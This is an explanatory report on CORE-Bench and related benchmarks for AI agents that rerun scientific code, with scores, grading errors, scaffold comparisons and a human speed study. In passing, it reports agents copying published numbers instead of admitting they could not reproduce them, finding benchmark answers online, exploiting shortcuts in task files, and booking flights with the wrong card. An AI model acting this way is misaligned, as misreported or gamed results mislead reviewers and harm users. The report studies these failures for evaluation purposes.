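| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44.44% | 32.59% | 16.30% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.56% | 37.78% | 6.67% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 8.89% | 2.22% | 2.22% |

These results are for the test papers. The CORE-Agent figures average three runs, and the AutoGPT figures come from one. For the best Hard score, the abstract of the journal version by Siegel and colleagues instead gives 19%, and the project website, Princeton University's *CORE*, gives 22.2%, which matches a single run. The models are long obsolete. Nadgir and colleagues returned to the benchmark in 2026, after newer agents had largely mastered it.

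With GPT-4o, CORE-Agent did almost as well on Medium as on Easy, so running a prepared command was not much of an obstacle. Without the prepared environment, its score fell by 36 points. The main difficulty of CORE-Bench Hard in 2024 was therefore installing old software. But the agent failed two tasks in five even when given all the output, so finding and reading the right result was also a substantial problem.

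The agent was also unreliable. Over three runs on Hard, it solved 14 of the 45 tasks (31%) at least once and only 4 every time. If all tasks had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, an agent with a 21.48% success rate would have solved about 52% of them at least once. The agent's 31% suggests that some tasks were beyond its ability and that more attempts would have helped less than this calculation implies.

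Raising the spending limit also helped little. The researchers stopped an agent once it had spent $4 on a task. When they raised the limit to $10 on the training papers, GPT-4o's accuracy on Hard rose from 26% to 31%, about two more papers, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed the same. Successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59. Successful agents finished quickly, while failing agents often kept trying to install the same library until they reached the limit. At limits below about $2.50, GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o.

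Agents were much more successful with Python than with R. According to Siegel and colleagues, R packages take longer to install, and R code often produces a whole PDF manuscript that the agent has to search. Questions about figures were also harder than written ones. On the Easy level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 87.88% of written questions correctly but only 59.26% of those that required reading an image. The effects of language and question type are hard to separate because computer science papers were mostly in Python and 25 of the 37 had only written questions, whereas most of the medical and social science papers had only questions about figures. Part of the apparent difficulty of R may therefore be the difficulty of reading plots.

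### How much adaptation an agent needs

A few days spent adapting AutoGPT tripled its accuracy on Hard. The researchers guessed that stronger models would need less adaptation, but their data only partly support this. On Easy, adaptation added 36 points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger one. On Hard, it added 14 and 15, so the stronger model benefited just as much.

*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, an essay that accompanied the benchmark, presents the group's broader conclusion. Its "we" includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so its opinions are the group's and not necessarily all Siegel's. The essay proposes measuring generality by how little human effort it takes to adapt a system to a new task, whereas people usually think of artificial general intelligence as one system that can do everything without modification. If a programmer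 can turn a general agent into a useful specialist in a few days, the economic effect may be large even if the original agent performs badly. By that standard, the group had underestimated AutoGPT.

The argument is good, but CORE-Agent is weak evidence for it, because the people who adapted the agent had also designed the benchmark and knew what kinds of question it contained. The adapted agent still failed almost four in five tasks on the realistic level, so the result showed that adaptation took little effort, but not that it was enough to make an agent useful.

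The essay is more skeptical about automating science as a whole. A month earlier, the company Sakana AI had released an "AI Scientist" that it described as fully automatic. The group objected that the system did not check whether its ideas were new and that Sakana had not asked any human to review the papers. They wrote that visions of automated science "aren't within reach, and lead to flawed science", and recommended using AI for narrower jobs such as checking reproducibility. They were judging the systems of September 2024, and their conclusion should not be extended to later ones. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Code completed 93.4% of 221 reproduction tasks.

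### Rerunning code and checking a paper

All 90 papers in CORE-Bench were reproducible, and the researchers knew this in advance. An agent therefore never has to conclude that a study's materials are broken. CORE-Agent's instructions state that there is no task it cannot do and that it should make its best guess when unsure. This is sensible advice for a test in which every question has an answer, but bad advice for a reviewer, who may need to report that a study cannot be reproduced.

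Siegel and colleagues say they wanted to measure whether agents can run a paper's code and report what it produces, not whether the results printed in the paper are correct, so they saw no need to include irreproducible papers. The scoring fits that aim, since the right answer is whatever the code produced when the researchers ran it. But they also hoped editors and conference organizers would use such agents to assess submissions. Editors mostly want to know which submissions can't be reproduced, and CORE-Bench doesn't include any papers of that kind.

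Code can also run without errors and still be wrong. In *REPRO-BENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a study of housing discrimination whose code gave the same value, zero, to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". When other researchers corrected the error, the main findings changed significantly. An agent that reran the uncorrected code would have earned full marks under CORE-Bench's rules.

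REPRO-Bench tests whether agents can catch such problems. It consists of 112 social science papers that human experts had already tried to reproduce. The agent gets the paper, its code and data, and a list of the main findings, and has to rate the paper on a scale:

- 1: the main findings are irreproducible.
- 2: the code has minor errors or inconsistencies.
- 3: there are small reporting problems, such as rounding errors.
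- 4: the main findings are fully reproducible.

CORE-Agent, with the same version of GPT-4o and the same $4 limit as in 2024, chose the right rating for 24 papers (21.4%), while random guessing would average 25%. Its judgement was better than this suggests, because it produced a valid rating for only 52 papers and was right on about 46% of those. Hu and colleagues then gave it a recommended workflow, warnings about common errors, and an instruction to write down a provisional rating before doing anything else. This version, REPRO-Agent, was right on 41 papers (36.6%) and produced a valid rating for 104, so much of the improvement may have come from answering more often. Both agents scored below the 43% they would have got by rating every paper 4, the correct rating for 48 of the papers.

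Alizadeh and colleagues address the problem differently in SocSci-Repro-Bench, whose 221 tasks come from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Ten tasks lack necessary data or code, and the agent should report that it cannot reproduce the result. The other 211 all gave identical results in three manual runs, so failures on those tasks can be attributed to the agent rather than the paper.

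Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 4.6, got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, did so for 35.8%. These figures can be compared with CORE-Agent's 21.48%, since CORE-Bench also requires every answer for a paper to be right, although the papers, models and scaffolds all differ. Claude Code fixed missing libraries and wrong file paths in every case, the kind of problem that had caused CORE-Agent to fail. It probably didn't succeed by remembering the published papers, because it did about as well on papers that appeared after its training data ended.

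Both agents recognized all ten impossible tasks. But when Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the original paper, Claude Code recognized only 63.3% of them and Codex 90.0%, even though their overall accuracy rose slightly. The agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. Each agent made only 30 attempts, three at each task, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is a problem for using agents as reviewers, because a reviewer has to read the paper to compare it with the code. All ten tasks also depend on noticing that something is missing, which is easier than finding a mistake in code that runs, as in the housing study.

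## What happened when agents mastered CORE-Bench

The group's next large project was the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), released as a preprint in October 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026. Siegel is the fifth of its 31 authors. HAL's harness resembles CORE-Bench's but works with many benchmarks. A developer writes a small Python function to connect an agent, and the harness records every model call and its cost. The researchers made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000.

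Some models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. Accuracy was the same or lower at the higher setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. According to the abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half the comparisons would go each way by chance. The result is therefore poor evidence that extra reasoning does harm, though it is a reason not to count on it to help.

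The logs contained problems that the accuracy scores did not show. The logs were far too long to read in full, so the researchers used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search logs for behavior the user describes, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. On a test of airline customer service, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. This earns a zero, the same as declining to answer, but would do a real customer much more harm. One scaffold for the airline test had some of the test's tasks in its prompt as examples, so the researchers threw out its results.

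### Declaring the benchmark solved

HAL's best early result on CORE-Bench Hard was 51.11%, from the CORE-Agent scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% with the same scaffold in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then sent the team a setup that ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which scored 77.78%. Kapoor announced the result on December 3 in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

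The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has results for four models in both scaffolds. The table shows each model's best score.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.22% | 77.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.44% | 62.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.33% | 46.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.11% | 42.22% |

Kapoor suggested two explanations for the jump with Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hurt a stronger one's performance. The new setup cost $87.16 for the whole test, compared with $412.42 for CORE-Agent with Opus 4.1, although the leaderboard's figures don't account for the discounts that providers give for repeated text.

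Faults in the grading made the automatic score too low. When CORE-Bench's three runs of a task had all given exactly the same number, the prediction interval had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. Kapoor and the HAL team judged Opus 4.5's answers correct on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth, whose dataset was no longer online. This raised the model's accuracy to 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks. It had passed 35 before, so one of the eight had presumably passed already. Kapoor thanked four colleagues, not including Siegel, for helping to check the results.

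The other agents on the leaderboard kept their automatic scores, so the 95.5% exaggerates Opus 4.5's lead over them. For the same reason, 78% is the better figure to compare with the 21% of 2024, and the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) uses it. The survey found few benchmarks that anyone had rerun on later models, although rerunning a benchmark is the only way to measure progress on the same tasks.

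### Repairing the old tasks

Developers usually replace a benchmark that agents have mastered with a harder one, but Nadgir and colleagues, including Siegel, went back to CORE-Bench. Their 2026 paper is about accuracy saturation, which is when the accuracies of the best agents are statistically indistinguishable. They argue that a saturated benchmark can still measure other things, and that strong agents expose faults in it that weak agents never reach. For example, most agents in 2024 got stuck installing software, so few got far enough for a wrong answer key to matter.

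The researchers searched the logs for correct work that had failed and for passes that an agent had not earned. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks:

- Seven had grading errors, such as rejecting an unrounded number when the answer key had a rounded one.
- Four were unsolvable, for example because the data had disappeared.
- Three had unclear or mistaken questions.
- One had the wrong answer in the key. The question asked for the highest value on an axis, and the key gave the lowest.

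Files already in the folder also allowed shortcuts in 20 tasks. For one question, an agent only had to count the table rows that contained the word "TRUE". Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 had at least one problem. The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, which brought CORE-Bench v1.1 to 39 tasks.

Because 20 tasks had shortcuts, the 95.5% score was weaker evidence of ability than it had seemed. But the best agents scored at least as high on v1.1, so shortcuts do not explain their success. The repairs may favor the agents slightly, because the researchers inspected every failure by hand but only the successes that Docent had flagged. They were therefore more likely to notice faults that had lowered an agent's score than faults that had raised it.

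The researchers also built CORE-Bench OOD, for "out of distribution", to check whether agents do as well in other fields. It has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The new benchmark partly addresses their own earlier criticism of CORE-Bench's holdout set. Twelve configurations of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, scored between 84.2% and 100% on it.

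A change of field may be a mild test. As Alizadeh and colleagues point out, the original social science tasks all came from CodeOcean, where the code is highly standardized. Their own benchmark draws on five repositories, and the ranking of two agents was reversed there:

| Agent | CORE-Bench v1.1 | SocSci-Repro-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 93.4% |

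Codex often failed on missing R packages and on file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. The conditions also differed, since Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web searches and Nadgir and colleagues allowed them. The software version may also matter, since GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate on v1.1 with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one. Near-perfect scores on v1.1 therefore do not guarantee similar results on less orderly code.

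### Why the top scores cannot be ranked

CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks of v1.1. Five configurations of Codex CLI tied for second place with 38 tasks (97.4%), though the paper's text mentions only four of the five configurations listed in its results table.

To decide whether such a gap means anything, Nadgir and colleagues used a method from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). Two accuracies s₁ and s₂ count as indistinguishable if the gap between them is no larger than

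1.96 · √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₂(1 − s₂)/m ),

where m is the effective number of tasks. The method sets m to the square root of the actual number, presumably because similar tasks do not provide independent evidence. For v1.1, m is about 6.2 and the margin is 12.4 percentage points, while the gap is 2.6.

The square root makes ties easy to find. On CORE-Bench OOD, with only 19 tasks, the margin is 28.8 points, so a score of 89.5% ties with 100%. On v1.1, however, the conclusion does not depend on the square root, because the margin is still 5.0 points with m set to the full 39. Even that is probably too small, since a perfect score adds nothing to the margin, as if the agent were certain to repeat it.

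Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top scores are also close to the highest possible. Otherwise it has stagnated, and a better agent might still score higher. Scores on v1.1 meet both conditions.

### Cost, confidence and scaffolds

On v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both reached 97.4% accuracy in Codex CLI, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. In 2024, the group called for leaderboards to show such cost differences.

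To measure reliability, the researchers ran five Codex CLI agents five times each and asked them after each task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. They were also no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so rechecking only the least confident answers would find no more mistakes than checking at random. This is a more serious problem than underconfidence, which users could adjust for if it were consistent. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands did not predict failure at the task.

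Using an easy benchmark also weakens this part of the study. At a 93% success rate, 975 runs produce only about 70 failures, or 14 per agent, which is a small sample for judging whether an agent can recognize its own mistakes. Harder tasks would produce more failures. A saturated benchmark is better suited to comparing costs, since the agents' accuracy is nearly equal.

The choice of scaffold made the largest difference. CORE-Agent produced both the highest and the lowest score on v1.1.

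| Model | CORE-Agent | Model developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

The developer's scaffold is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4. OpenCode is an open-source alternative. GPT-5.4 ran at high effort in OpenCode and at medium effort otherwise.

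GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved 17 of them in Codex CLI at the same effort. In one of those 17, CORE-Agent's links to the data were broken. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the model ran the code, which crashed because a file path was too long for the system. The model worked out the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer.

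That example fits a pattern across scaffolds. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of an error and fixed it, but only 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Codex CLI used direct fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%. CORE-Agent also relied heavily on reading answers from images of plots. This usually worked after the code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on running it.

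These results complicate the explanations Kapoor offered in December. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, which it should not have done if CORE-Agent's instructions hold strong models back. The gap for Opus 4.5 shrank from 36 points on the old benchmark to 8 on v1.1. The tasks and the grading had both changed, so it is unclear how much of the original gap was due to the scaffold.

The comparison was also not quite even, because CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, so with more time it might have matched CORE-Agent's perfect score. GPT-5.4's poor result in CORE-Agent is more surprising because it had the longer limit.

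### Timing people with and without an agent

The last part of the study measured uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it. Five coauthors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers. Half were award-winning machine learning papers, and half were social science papers that the Institute for Replication, a group that checks published studies, had already examined. All five had a master's degree in data science, so Siegel was presumably not one of them.

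Each evaluator worked on ten papers, five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and five without AI, for a total of 50 sessions. Both the papers and the use of AI were assigned at random, and every paper had at least one session with AI and one without. Each session was limited to three hours.

Some papers are harder than others and some people work faster, so the researchers used a model that allows for both:

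log(duration) = α + β·manual + paper effect + evaluator effect + error,

where "manual" is 1 for a session without AI and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was 0.7485. Since e^0.7485 is 2.11, work without AI took 2.11 times as long (p = 0.00176). The reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

The true factor may be higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. The comparison also measured session length rather than human work. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help after the evaluator started it, so people probably saved more effort than time.

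In the other six, a person stepped in. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of data until the evaluator told it to consult the paper. Another calculated that training 40 models from scratch would take over ten days and stopped to ask what to do. It and the evaluator agreed to use models already trained for the paper.

The experiment is better evidence about speed than about quality. The researchers had no independently verified answers, so they could only compare results with the published values. Assisted sessions matched the published value 18 times out of 25, and manual sessions 15 times out of 25. But five of the manual sessions failed because they ran out of time. Among sessions that finished, 72% matched with the agent and 75% without it.

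A match is also weaker evidence when it comes from an agent. The agents had the paper, which included the number they were supposed to reach, and Alizadeh and colleagues had found that agents with access to a paper sometimes copy its results. The prompt in this experiment instructed the agents to reproduce the result only by running the code, which should have reduced the risk of copying.

Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators were co-authors who knew when they were using AI. The evaluators may have worked more slowly without it, even unintentionally, so the researchers published the session logs to let others check for this. Five people and 20 papers are also too few to tell whether the benefit is the same in every field, and award-winning papers may have unusually good code. People may also understand a study better if they reproduce it by hand, which the experiment did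 not measure.

A speedup of about two is still plausible, given how large the effect was and how often the agents worked alone. That figure applies to GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to the references in *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, and has released more models since. The official leaderboard does not cover these newer models, because the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team has stopped adding models while it works on measuring reliability.
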